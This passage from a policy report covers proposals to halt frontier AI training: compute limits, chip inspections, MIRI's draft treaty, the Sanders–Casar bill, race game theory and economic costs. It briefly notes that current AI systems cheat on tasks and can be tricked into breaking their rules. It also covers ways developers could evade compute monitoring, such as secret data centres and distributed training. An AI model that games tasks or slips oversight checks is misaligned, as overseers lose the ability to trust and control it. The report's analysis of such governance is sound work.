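| 10²⁴ (MIRI: illegal above this) | 28,900 days | 5 years | 2.9 days |
| 10²⁵ (US bill) | 289,000 days | 50 years | 29 days |

The 16-chip column shows the reason for MIRI's limit on private holdings, since someone who stayed within it would need five years to reach the forbidden size. The last column shows that a company with 10,000 chips could complete a forbidden run in about three days, so monthly visits would be too infrequent and a person or device would have to monitor the chips constantly.

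### What an inspector could see

An inspector who arrived during the 29-day run would find plenty of evidence. The chips would have cost about $310 million at the 2025 price. With their cooling, they would draw around 14 megawatts, enough for more than 10,000 American homes. Training would also keep them busy around the clock, whereas use of a public service usually falls at night.

An inspector would struggle to tell this example run apart from the other work on the site. At a site with 100,000 chips, it would use a tenth of them, and neither a satellite picture nor the electricity meter would show what that tenth was doing. GPT-6 Astra is much easier to spot because, by Fithian's figures, it took at least 40 times as much chip time as the example.

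Traffic inside the building is a better clue to whether chips are training a model. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange adjustments to keep their copies of it in step, whereas chips that answer questions send out little more than text. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes using this difference. The cables between racks of chips carry about 400 gigabytes a second. A government could order companies to replace them with ordinary connections that carry 100 megabytes a second, or attach simple devices that confirm a rate as low as 100 kilobytes a second.

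The post's own figures allow a rough check of whether the lower limit is tolerable. Google had computing capacity worth about 3 million H100s in late 2025 and processed 480 trillion tokens, or word fragments, a month. Spread over racks of 100 chips, that is about 6,000 tokens, or 25 kilobytes, a second for each rack. If only a tenth of the chips were handling text, the racks in use would need 250 kilobytes a second, which would break the limit, and pictures and video would need more. The limit would therefore need adjusting, but there is plenty of room to raise it, since 250 kilobytes a second is less than a millionth of what the cables carry now.

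MIRI's treaty text allows such restrictions. *Article VII*, a draft clause on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, a book by MIRI's leaders, lets a new international agency limit the speed of the links between chips. If the agency cannot verify what some chips are doing, their owner must switch them off, and inspectors must keep confirming that they stay off. Scher and colleagues eventually want tamper-resistant checks built into chips so that owners face fewer inspections. For now they insist on physical access, because remote checks are at an early stage and an owner could defeat some of them by refusing to update a chip's software.

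Someone might instead avoid data centres by linking many small groups of chips over the internet. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that this is not a major concern. The largest successful training run of this kind reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips. The essay also cites an estimate that training a frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers.

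That is reassuring about frontier models but less so about MIRI's lower limits. If "frontier scale" means a run like Astra's, at least 4 × 10²⁶ operations, then 0.1% of it is about 4 × 10²³. Training runs on scattered chips have therefore already reached about forty times the size at which MIRI would require approval, though less than half the size it would forbid.

### Research

Limits on training become less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take less than 10²⁴, MIRI's upper threshold, in a little over two years. Four years after that, a developer could train it without having to report it. Inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips and eventually home computers, which Scher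 and colleagues doubt is possible and think would be wrong.

Progress also comes in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations required by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at once. Another such jump could weaken the treaty with little warning, and an entirely different approach to AI might need far less compute from the start.

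The draft therefore forbids research that advances general AI towards superintelligence or helps people evade the checks. It exempts work on specific applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but argue that these are necessary. They cite earlier limits on nuclear and chemical weapons research, and US restrictions on publishing nuclear work.

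Laboratories, universities and individual researchers all control some of this work, and a good idea may need only a whiteboard. The main hope for enforcement is that few people have the skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only methods from a permitted list. An unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

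*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds a review of training data, which developers carefully filter and classify, so that inspectors would also detect improvements in the data. Both reviews work only on chips that inspectors know about, so a developer with a secret data centre could create a better algorithm and train with it undetected.

AI agents make this worse. If a model can do restricted research, inspectors must make sure that nobody is using it for that, which means classifying users' requests. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so the paper concludes that this check would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant groups of chips.

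Chip checks can at least produce an estimate of how much computing has escaped monitoring. Research checks depend largely on people talking and on governments monitoring scientists who have done nothing wrong. MIRI's team accepts that officials could abuse such powers, but argues that a private race to superintelligence, which might leave between one and ten people in control of the technology, is the greater threat to freedom. It would limit abuse through narrow legal authority, transparency and shared international control. That answer will satisfy only readers who already expect superintelligence soon, because others will see the surveillance as a certain harm and the danger as doubtful.

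### Governing MIRI's agreement

The United States and China would lead the coalition and begin as the only members of its Executive Council. A technical body would set the detailed limits and run the checks, but the two countries could also verify each other's compliance by their own means. Other countries would join for security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, or under pressure from sanctions. Members would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty. They could also go beyond sanctions to disrupt a determined project to build superintelligence, just as some countries have gone beyond sanctions to stop breaches of arms-control agreements.

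MIRI's team does not expect governments to accept all this at once, so it proposes a staged start modelled on the history of arms control. Countries would first share information and build trust, then take on more demanding obligations as political support grows.

The draft also lets existing chips keep running, a concession that some supporters of a halt dislike. A country that broke the agreement could therefore begin a forbidden training run quickly, leaving the others little time to react. If the world instead destroyed its AI chips and dismantled the supply chain, a cheating country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose the lighter version so that people could keep using today's models, and they rely on inspection and firm enforcement to offset the risk.

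That choice may be weaker now. The authors wrote in 2025 that a halt must come before anyone trains AI that could "substantially automate AI development itself". After that point, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training, by more invasive means. METR's November findings at Anthropic suggest that the industry has reached that point or is close to it. A treaty drafted today would probably need rules on the use of models from the start.

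### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate on 23 September 2026, and Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, introduced it in the House the next day. Its three main parts are a permanent ban on superintelligence, a temporary pause on advanced AI and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence.

The pause described in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the department's head would revise every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune (train further) a covered system, and companies could not deploy unreleased ones. After the pause, developers would have to file plans before starting work and get approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’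 ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Under the bill, individuals who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a legal action that forces it to dissolve (MeriTalk, *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, compares the prison terms with existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Even so, some staff at leading AI companies support the bill, including an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

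Most of the argument will be over the bill's definitions. In the sponsors' summary, superintelligence includes any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Most definitions require much more than matching human performance, and a prosecutor might argue that some current models qualify under this one. The bill also bans any system with one of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence, including the ability to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research.

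Reason's article points out that the sponsors, in announcing the bill, attributed that last trait to today's models, which they said "can automate research to build smarter AI". By their own description, the precursor clause would permanently outlaw systems that companies already sell, whatever happened to the pause. The summary softens this a little, since the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Casar has also said that the bill would not pause all AI. But what he and Sanders call a ban on superintelligence could in effect ban today's most advanced models, and courts would have to decide how far it reached.

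Casar has since suggested a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thinks some Republicans might support. The existing bill uses the term once without defining it, so drafters would have to start nearly from scratch. Writing a clear definition would be hard because engineers already use AI agents for ordinary programming as well as for improving models. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but asked for a more measured approach.

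Neither version has left committee, and both lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and co-sponsor of the House bill, wants her party to take up the pause and the ban on the first day of the next Congress. Even if the bill passed, it could not stop a laboratory in another country, but it would direct the US government to seek international agreements and use export controls, which MIRI's treaty would also need.

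### Ending a halt

The proposals differ in what would end a halt. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the pause would end when a government department had enough staff and a set of rules, which a well-run department might achieve in a year or two. Sanders's data-centre moratorium would end when Congress passed a law. The plan for inference-only chips has a date, about ten years away. None of these conditions depends directly on whether anyone has learned to control more capable AI.

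MIRI's draft agreement suggests keeping the halt in place until alignment research has a record of several years of solving the problems it sets itself, and there is a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence. Its other conditions are strong controls on misuse and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Leaders could add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues concede that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but they prefer to prepare for decades because governments can shorten a long halt more easily than extend a short one.

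Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House in 2025, has objected that nobody can show that a superintelligence is safe without building it. If he is right, a rule that requires proof of safety first would be a permanent ban, even if it isn't called one.

Supporters of a halt can reply that regulators approve medicines in stages. A company must produce laboratory evidence before giving a new drug to a few volunteers, and results from those volunteers before giving it to thousands. MIRI's monitored project would allow a similar process, in which researchers build a more capable model only after they understand the last one. Existing models could also provide much of the evidence. Scher and colleagues point out that developers still cannot stop current systems from cheating on tasks or being tricked by users into breaking their rules, and researchers can work on these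 problems without a superintelligence.

These replies only partly answer the objection, because MIRI's own argument about the first critical try also applies to a staged project. A government that ended the halt would still be gambling, though with better odds, and the exit conditions would have to state how much remaining risk it could accept.

Ball's point also affects what research a halt would permit. If covered systems cannot be fine-tuned during the US pause, researchers could not use a frontier model to repeat Anthropic's 2024 experiment with secret instructions, even though such a study might help justify ending the pause. Lawmakers could exempt this work inside monitored facilities, but they would then need inspectors who can tell it from capability research.

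## Whether companies and rival states would keep to a halt

The usual objection to a halt is that a country or company that stops alone will fall behind its rivals. This objection depends on three assumptions: a lead in AI brings large profits or military power, stopping alone does not make the world much safer because rivals will build the same systems, and nobody can count on those rivals to stop. If all three are true, each party will carry on, even if every one of them would prefer that everyone stopped.

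On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said they agreed. Two months later, Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, set a record on an index of AI capability (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Amodei had not asked for a halt, so he broke no promise, but general agreement did not persuade anyone to slow down first.

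A government can solve this problem among companies on its territory by passing a law that binds them all. No authority can bind the United States and China this way, so the objection is strongest between states. The table shows how each country ranks the four possible outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | B halts | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 1, B: 4 |
| **A races** | A: 4, B: 1 | A: 2, B: 2 |

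In a simple model, two rival companies or states, A and B, each choose whether to halt AI development or keep racing, and each scores the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). If B halts, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by halting. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by halting. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, when they could have had 3 by halting. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to halt does not solve it, because each side would gain by breaking the promise.

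### When winning is itself dangerous

The ranking above treats racing alone as the best outcome, which makes sense only if the winner can control what it builds. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which models two states competing to build superintelligence. Each state either races or pauses. Racing improves a state's chance of building superintelligence first, but a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of it, which harms both states.

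A safe win is worth 1. Watching the rival win safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, from 0 (none) to 1 (winner takes all). Loss of control costs each state C. A state's expected payoff is then

p × [s − (1 − s)C] + (1 − p) × [t(1 − W) − (1 − t)C]

where p is its chance of winning, s is the chance that it keeps control if it wins, and t is the same chance for its rival. Both s and t are 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races.

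The table shows this formula applied to two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with technological uncertainty at the paper's low setting (σ = 0.1). At that setting, a state that races while the other pauses wins 82% of the time.

| Payoff to a state when | C = 0 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races and its rival pauses | 0.69 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
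| It pauses and its rival races | 0.18 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.43 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

When C is 0, losing control is no worse than losing the race, and the states are back in a prisoner's dilemma. When C is 3, a state does best by copying its rival. If its rival pauses, it gets 0.50 by pausing rather than 0.33 by racing, but if its rival races, it should race too. Both pausing and both racing are stable, so the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other. When C is 10, a state should pause whatever its rival does.

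With these settings, a joint pause becomes stable once C exceeds about 1.6, and pausing alone becomes worthwhile at about 8.9. The condition for a joint pause is that each state finds

C ≥ W × q × (1 − e^(−B)) ÷ (1 − s) − 1

where q is its chance of losing if both make the same choice, and B, equal to (1 − s)/σ, measures the speed it gains by racing. Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the 1.6 to about 0.8, and so does doubling the technological uncertainty. A halt is therefore easier to sustain when second place is tolerable and when nobody is sure that a sprint would succeed.

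By the same formula, a country that leads has less reason to refuse a halt than the country behind it, though politicians usually argue the opposite. If one state would win an equal contest three times in four, it would join a pause once C exceeded about 0.3. Its rival would hold out until C reached about 2.9, because it has more to gain from a sprint while the leader is standing still. If the leader's chance were nine in ten, it would pause even against a racing rival once C passed about 1, and the rival would keep racing until C reached about 3.7. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion".

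Most of this depends on the assumed 15% risk. That figure is based on surveys in which 38% to 51% of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes, but no survey produced it directly. If racing gave the same gain in speed at a 1% risk, C would have to exceed about 38 before two equal states settled on a pause. A government that considers human extinction hundreds of times worse than losing a geopolitical contest would still pause, but one that thinks the worst case is a costly accident would not.

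"Pause" also means something milder in the model than in most calls for a halt. A pausing state can still win (it has an 18% chance against an equal rival that races), and if both states pause, one of them eventually wins a safe superintelligence. MIRI's halt could last decades and might produce no superintelligence, so a government that wants the benefits soon would value it below 0.50.

The authors list further simplifications. Their states choose only once, whereas real governments could adjust each year. The states also cannot keep building while spending more on safety, which the authors expect to be rational in some narrow circumstances. The authors expect that a third or fourth serious competitor would make a joint pause harder. They treat each country as a single decision-maker, although a president facing an election may care more about the next two years than about the national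 interest. They accept that a halt in everyone's interest could still fail if countries had no way to check compliance. The model also leaves out a factor that favors a halt, the danger of the race before anyone wins it. For example, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) includes the argument that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

Governments act on the danger they perceive, and Roussel and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, think governments increasingly see AI as dangerous. Their main political evidence is President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results, the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries signed that November, and the safety institutes that followed. But Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, so the trend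 has not been steady.

### What Washington and Beijing have said and agreed

On 14 September, two days after Amodei's appeal, Trump phoned Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and said of the idea that AI would take over, "The whole thing is a hoax." Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that he also accused the critics of helping people who wanted to stop AI, possibly including China.

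China's foreign ministry responded to the appeal the same day. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* reports that he was asked about both the appeal and Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatened American security, so he may have been rejecting the claim more than the idea of slowing down. He did not say whether China would accept a limit that applied equally to both countries.

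Chinese suspicion of a slowdown is understandable because a freeze would preserve the American lead. An editorial in Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, described Amodei's essay as an attempt to curb China's development. Mint adds that senior Chinese AI executives have generally not asked for a slowdown on safety grounds. But in its updated safety framework, China's internet regulator now stresses the need to monitor whether AI could outgrow human control.

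Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later in September. Before the meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. After the talks, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress because it was behind, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Within days, he had gone from describing China as content with the present course to describing it as trying to halt it.

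The two governments did agree to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The documents call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. He did not say whether the incident channel was working, as VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted.

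Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when negotiations would start.

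None of these agreements limits what either country may train. They resemble the information-sharing that MIRI's team proposes as the first stage of a treaty, and a working incident channel would give each side some practice in believing the other. Trump's move from "hoax" to "guardrails" in ten weeks also suggests that a government's view of the danger can change quickly, though it could change back just as quickly. The two countries are still competing, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries.

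### How close the followers are

In September Trump said the American lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". Comparisons of public models suggest a smaller lead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag of models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. For each one, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score on an index of AI progress. On 3 December the best Chinese open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

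Followers lag further behind in hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute found in July that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for the Chinese model GLM-5.3. These comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released, so the gap between the two countries' best laboratories may be wider.

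Even so, the lead is short compared with the proposed halts. A six-month American pause, the length the 2023 letter requested, would use up the whole three-month lead and last about as long as the lead in hacking. The ten-year halt that Fithian and his co-authors propose would not be feasible for one country alone if Chinese laboratories could keep up their recent pace.

It is doubtful that Chinese laboratories could keep advancing if American companies halted. Much of their progress may come from distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one, although several of them deny relying on it. If American companies stopped producing better models, these laboratories would have nothing new to copy. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that stronger defences against distillation and tighter chip rules could already stretch the Chinese lag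 to nine months.

Chinese laboratories also have far fewer chips. *Huawei Horinger* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, uses satellite images and sales records to estimate the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest. It puts the capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, rising to about 141,000 in early 2028. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre in the world, and that the limit is chips rather than electricity. Epoch AI also found that the capacity of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, the largest site's capacity would grow about sixfold in the 18 months in which Horinger's is expected to grow 1.7-fold.

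Huawei is unlikely to close the gap with Nvidia soon. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-speed memory as Huawei and will get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte, for roughly 100 times as much computing in total. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues.

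On a conservative reading of Fithian's figures for GPT-6 Astra (100,000 H100-class chips for four months), Horinger could still complete a run of that size in about five months. China could therefore probably reach today's frontier during an American halt, but would struggle to move far beyond it at the present rate. The United States would lose its lead within a year or so and then fall behind slowly. That outcome is milder than the race objection implies, but a president would be unlikely to choose it. Roussel and colleagues conjecture, however, that a joint pause becomes more stable when neither side knows exactly how far ahead or behind it is.

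### Three earlier halts

Past halts to research by governments and scientists give some evidence of what happens to the work. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, in which researchers splice genes from one organism into another. Laboratories generally complied. The pause lasted only seven months, until about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and replaced it with safety precautions that varied with the danger of the experiment.

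The rules that followed were less effective once a valuable product was in sight. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned them into guidelines that bound only laboratories taking its grants. Within a year, a University of California team competing to clone an insulin gene had used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the results and started again. A rival Harvard group led by Walter Gilbert took its work on the human gene to a high-security laboratory in England. The new company Genentech won the race by building its insulin gene from chemicals, which the guidelines did not cover.

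Berg's pause had advantages that an AI halt would lack. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and many of the scientists feared for their own safety. No company had yet built a business on the technique, and the scientists knew that a conference would soon revisit the question.

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new gain-of-function experiments that it expected to make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The pause initially covered about 20 NIH projects, and officials exempted around half of them. The rest stopped until December 2017, when a new review process replaced the pause. Private investors had little reason to replace the grants because they could not sell a more contagious virus.

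The pause did not bind foreign laboratories that received no American funding, and its definition caused trouble even when American money was involved. In 2016 the NIH decided that the pause did not cover a plan, partly funded by an American grant, to build hybrid bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Critics have since argued that the pause should have covered it.

The third case involved much more money. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to existing cell lines. Private funders could still pay for new ones, as the biotechnology company Geron had done for the first successful work in 1998. In 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research, and Harvard opened an institute that relied on private donations. Some work also went abroad. Roger Pedersen, a leading researcher in San Francisco,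 moved to Cambridge, England, in 2001.

The economists Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern later used citations to estimate what American scientists would have published without the funding limit. Actual output was 35–40% lower, mostly between 2001 and 2003. Scientists at elite universities and those with foreign collaborators then drove a recovery. The limit therefore slowed the field for a few years and shifted it towards people who could find other money. President Obama lifted the limit in 2009.

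### Withdrawing money and forbidding the work

Bush withdrew money from stem-cell research but left the work legal. Germany has made it a crime since 1991 to destroy an embryo to obtain stem cells. Donors could not get around that ban, so German researchers imported cell lines from countries where deriving them was legal. The ban was much more effective within Germany than Bush's policy was in the United States, but it had no force abroad.

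Withdrawing public money would affect AI even less than it affected stem-cell research, because companies pay for most frontier AI. An appeal to private investors, like the one civil society groups made in September, has a similar weakness because an investor who sells shares must sell them to someone else. The gain-of-function pause worked on the research it targeted because government was nearly the only customer, whereas frontier AI has hundreds of millions of customers.

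A legal ban on frontier training would apply to every company in the country that passed it, however the company was funded. Companies could try to move, as Gilbert's group did, but a large AI project is harder to move than a biology experiment. The chips are mostly in the United States, and a replacement site needs years of construction and a great deal of power. On 20 November Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. He wants them to build at home, but a government that enforced the same rule during a halt would block the most obvious way to avoid it.

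## What a halt would cost and how much risk would justify it

A halt would have drawbacks even if every government complied. Patients would wait longer for treatments that better AI might discover, investors would lose money, and governments would need new powers to catch violators. Several scholars have estimated how high the risk of extinction must be to justify a halt. Their answers range from less than 1% to 97%.

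### What continuing could bring

Supporters of continued investment point out that the world without better AI is not safe either. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book on superintelligence drew wide attention to its dangers, estimates in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that disease, ageing and other causes kill 170,000 people a day. He also thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health. At the present rate, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year halt. Better AI could have saved only some of them, because new medicines must pass clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. But if it would have saved even 1%, about 6 million more people would die because of the halt.

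More capable AI could also speed up economic growth. New ideas have driven much of the growth of the past few centuries, and the people who produce them need years of education. An AI researcher is a program, so "you can just spin up a million instances of it", the Stanford economist Charles Jones says in *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. Jones considers growth of 10% a year, an optimistic figure, instead of the usual 2% in the United States. After ten years, people would have 2.2 times the income they would have had with 2% growth.

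In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner allow for larger gains. They argue that human labour limits output as long as some essential tasks need people. If machines could do every task, output could grow as fast as companies added chips and robots, perhaps 20–30% a year. But people would also have to hand over the main decisions in business and government, since slow human decisions would hold back growth. Handing over those decisions would therefore bring both the largest gains and the gravest danger.

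A halt on frontier training would give up that prospect but not today's benefits, because people could keep using existing models. Growiec and Prettner cite estimates that AI limited to particular tasks would raise growth by a small to moderate amount. Much of that gain could survive a halt.

Governments also want the strategic advantage of having the best models for intelligence, weapons and cyber defence. A halt would also keep rivals from gaining this advantage, if they complied. It would not remove the dangers of existing models, and Bostrom warns that it would prolong them by denying defenders better tools. The Bank of England was unsure in July whether better AI helps attackers or defenders more, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026).

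### Growth and markets that depend on AI

The building boom is already large enough to affect American growth. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $96 billion more on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, an increase equal to roughly 1.2% of American GDP for the quarter. Their direct contribution to growth is smaller, because GDP counts only domestic production, and the companies import many of their chips and build some data centres abroad. But the figure also leaves out other builders and any extra spending by shareholders who feel richer.

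Much of the money invested in AI is now borrowed. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Milliken and Seers) describes the Bank's warning of 26 November. The companies building the largest data centres were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026, and the AI sector as a whole was borrowing more in a year than most governments, including Britain's. The Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in a company that uses the money to buy its chips. If that company fails, the chipmaker loses both an investment and a customer.

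Share prices depend on the same expectations. For these to be met, according to the Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026), companies must complete the infrastructure, lenders must keep lending, and businesses must adopt AI fast enough to generate the forecast profits. A halt on frontier training would remove one of the main reasons for building the largest sites, and lenders might then withdraw. LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026) reported that in a hypothetical case the Bank considered in July, a sharp fall in AI shares cut British GDP by as much as 2.2 percentage points.

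The damage could also reach government finances. Economic forecasts now assume that AI will raise productivity, so the Bank of England warned in September that lower expectations could hit government debt as well as shares. The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns* adds that AI shares had swung wildly on fears of a slowdown in development. Investors would probably react much more strongly to a halt.

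So far, markets have absorbed the falls. The Bank found that a drop in AI shares in July did not spread to core markets. The Business Times' version of the November story reports that major share indices had lost around 4–6% in three months, again with limited effects elsewhere. A legal halt would put more strain on markets, because investors could not expect the lost profits to return until the law changed.

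Supporters of a halt can answer that a crash may come anyway. If AI profits disappoint, a halt would only bring the losses forward, and if companies keep borrowing, a halt now would cost less than one in three years. This is a fair argument for acting early, but investors may be right about the profits. Other businesses might not benefit from the freed money either, since the Bank saw little evidence in July that AI was crowding them out of credit markets.

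Even a severe recession would be small compared with human extinction, so the market argument matters most as a reason a halt might not last. Voters who lost jobs and savings might demand an end to it. Bostrom also fears that people who expect to stay poor would come to see politics as a fight over a fixed amount of wealth, and that conflict would increase.

### What happens when training resumes

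A halt could make AI progress more abrupt. Suppose governments forbid large training runs, but factories keep making chips because people still want to use existing models, and researchers keep improving training methods. The accumulated chips and methods are called an overhang. When the halt ends, a developer can use them all at once, and might jump straight to a model that would otherwise have come several generations later. Developers would not have learned from the failures of the models in between, and the public would not have had time to adapt to them.

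According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest data centre doubles every seven months. MIRI's team uses an estimate that better methods cut the number of operations needed by two-thirds each year. The table shows how much more effective computing a developer would have after two years if both trends continued.

| What stops for two years | More chips | Better methods | Total jump |
|---|---|---|---|
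| Large training runs | 11-fold | 9-fold | About 100-fold |
| Training runs and chip production | None | 9-fold | 9-fold |
| Training runs, chip production and research | None | None | None |

The figure in the first row is probably too high, because companies would have less reason to build enormous sites if they could not train new models, and researchers would discover fewer improvements without large experiments. No government has halted AI training, so the evidence for an overhang consists of these trends rather than a case in which an overhang caused harm.

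The main reply, covered in the other rows, is that governments can halt chip production too. A switch to inference-only chips would remove most of the hardware overhang, but methods would still improve. MIRI's draft treaty, which also restricts research, would leave the smallest overhang but require the most surveillance.

Governments could also end a halt in stages. If they let the maximum size of a training run triple every six months, a 100-fold increase would take about two years. They would need to keep inspecting data centres throughout, because a developer with access to the whole stock of chips would be tempted to skip the stages.

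### Policing a long halt

A halt becomes harder to enforce as computing gets cheaper. In 2023 the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett pointed out that the price of computing had halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. If a ban on chip production made computing eleven times as expensive, about a decade of progress at that rate would bring the price back down. He also cited an estimate that training human-level AI might eventually need only about 10²⁴ operations, a amount of computing that cost around $1 million at the time. MIRI has proposed the same number as the upper limit for training runs, so a treaty might eventually have to forbid runs that many small companies could afford.

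Barnett concluded that a halt could probably last more than a few decades only under a global police state. He pointed to tax havens, which governments broadly agree are harmful but have failed to eliminate because low taxes attract so much money to the countries that set them. A country that secretly built advanced AI could gain far more. He also doubted that the harm would end with the halt, since people who had lived under such surveillance might remain distrustful for generations.

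The argument is weaker against a halt that closes the advanced chip factories. Computing gets cheaper because those factories keep improving, and the factories are few and hard to hide. Cheaper training methods would still be a problem because they don't need a factory. MIRI's answer is to restrict research, which is the part of its treaty closest to what Barnett fears.

Enforcement could also cause a war. Governments would accuse one another of cheating, and an innocent one might struggle to prove its innocence, because a data centre that serves the public can look much like one that also trains models. MIRI's draft would let members go beyond sanctions and disrupt a superintelligence project, which would be extremely dangerous if the project belonged to a nuclear power. Bostrom adds that a halt with a military exemption could move AI work from companies to armed forces, where the public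 sees less of it and the focus is on destructive uses. An uncontrolled race could also lead to war, and nobody has a reliable way to compare the two risks.

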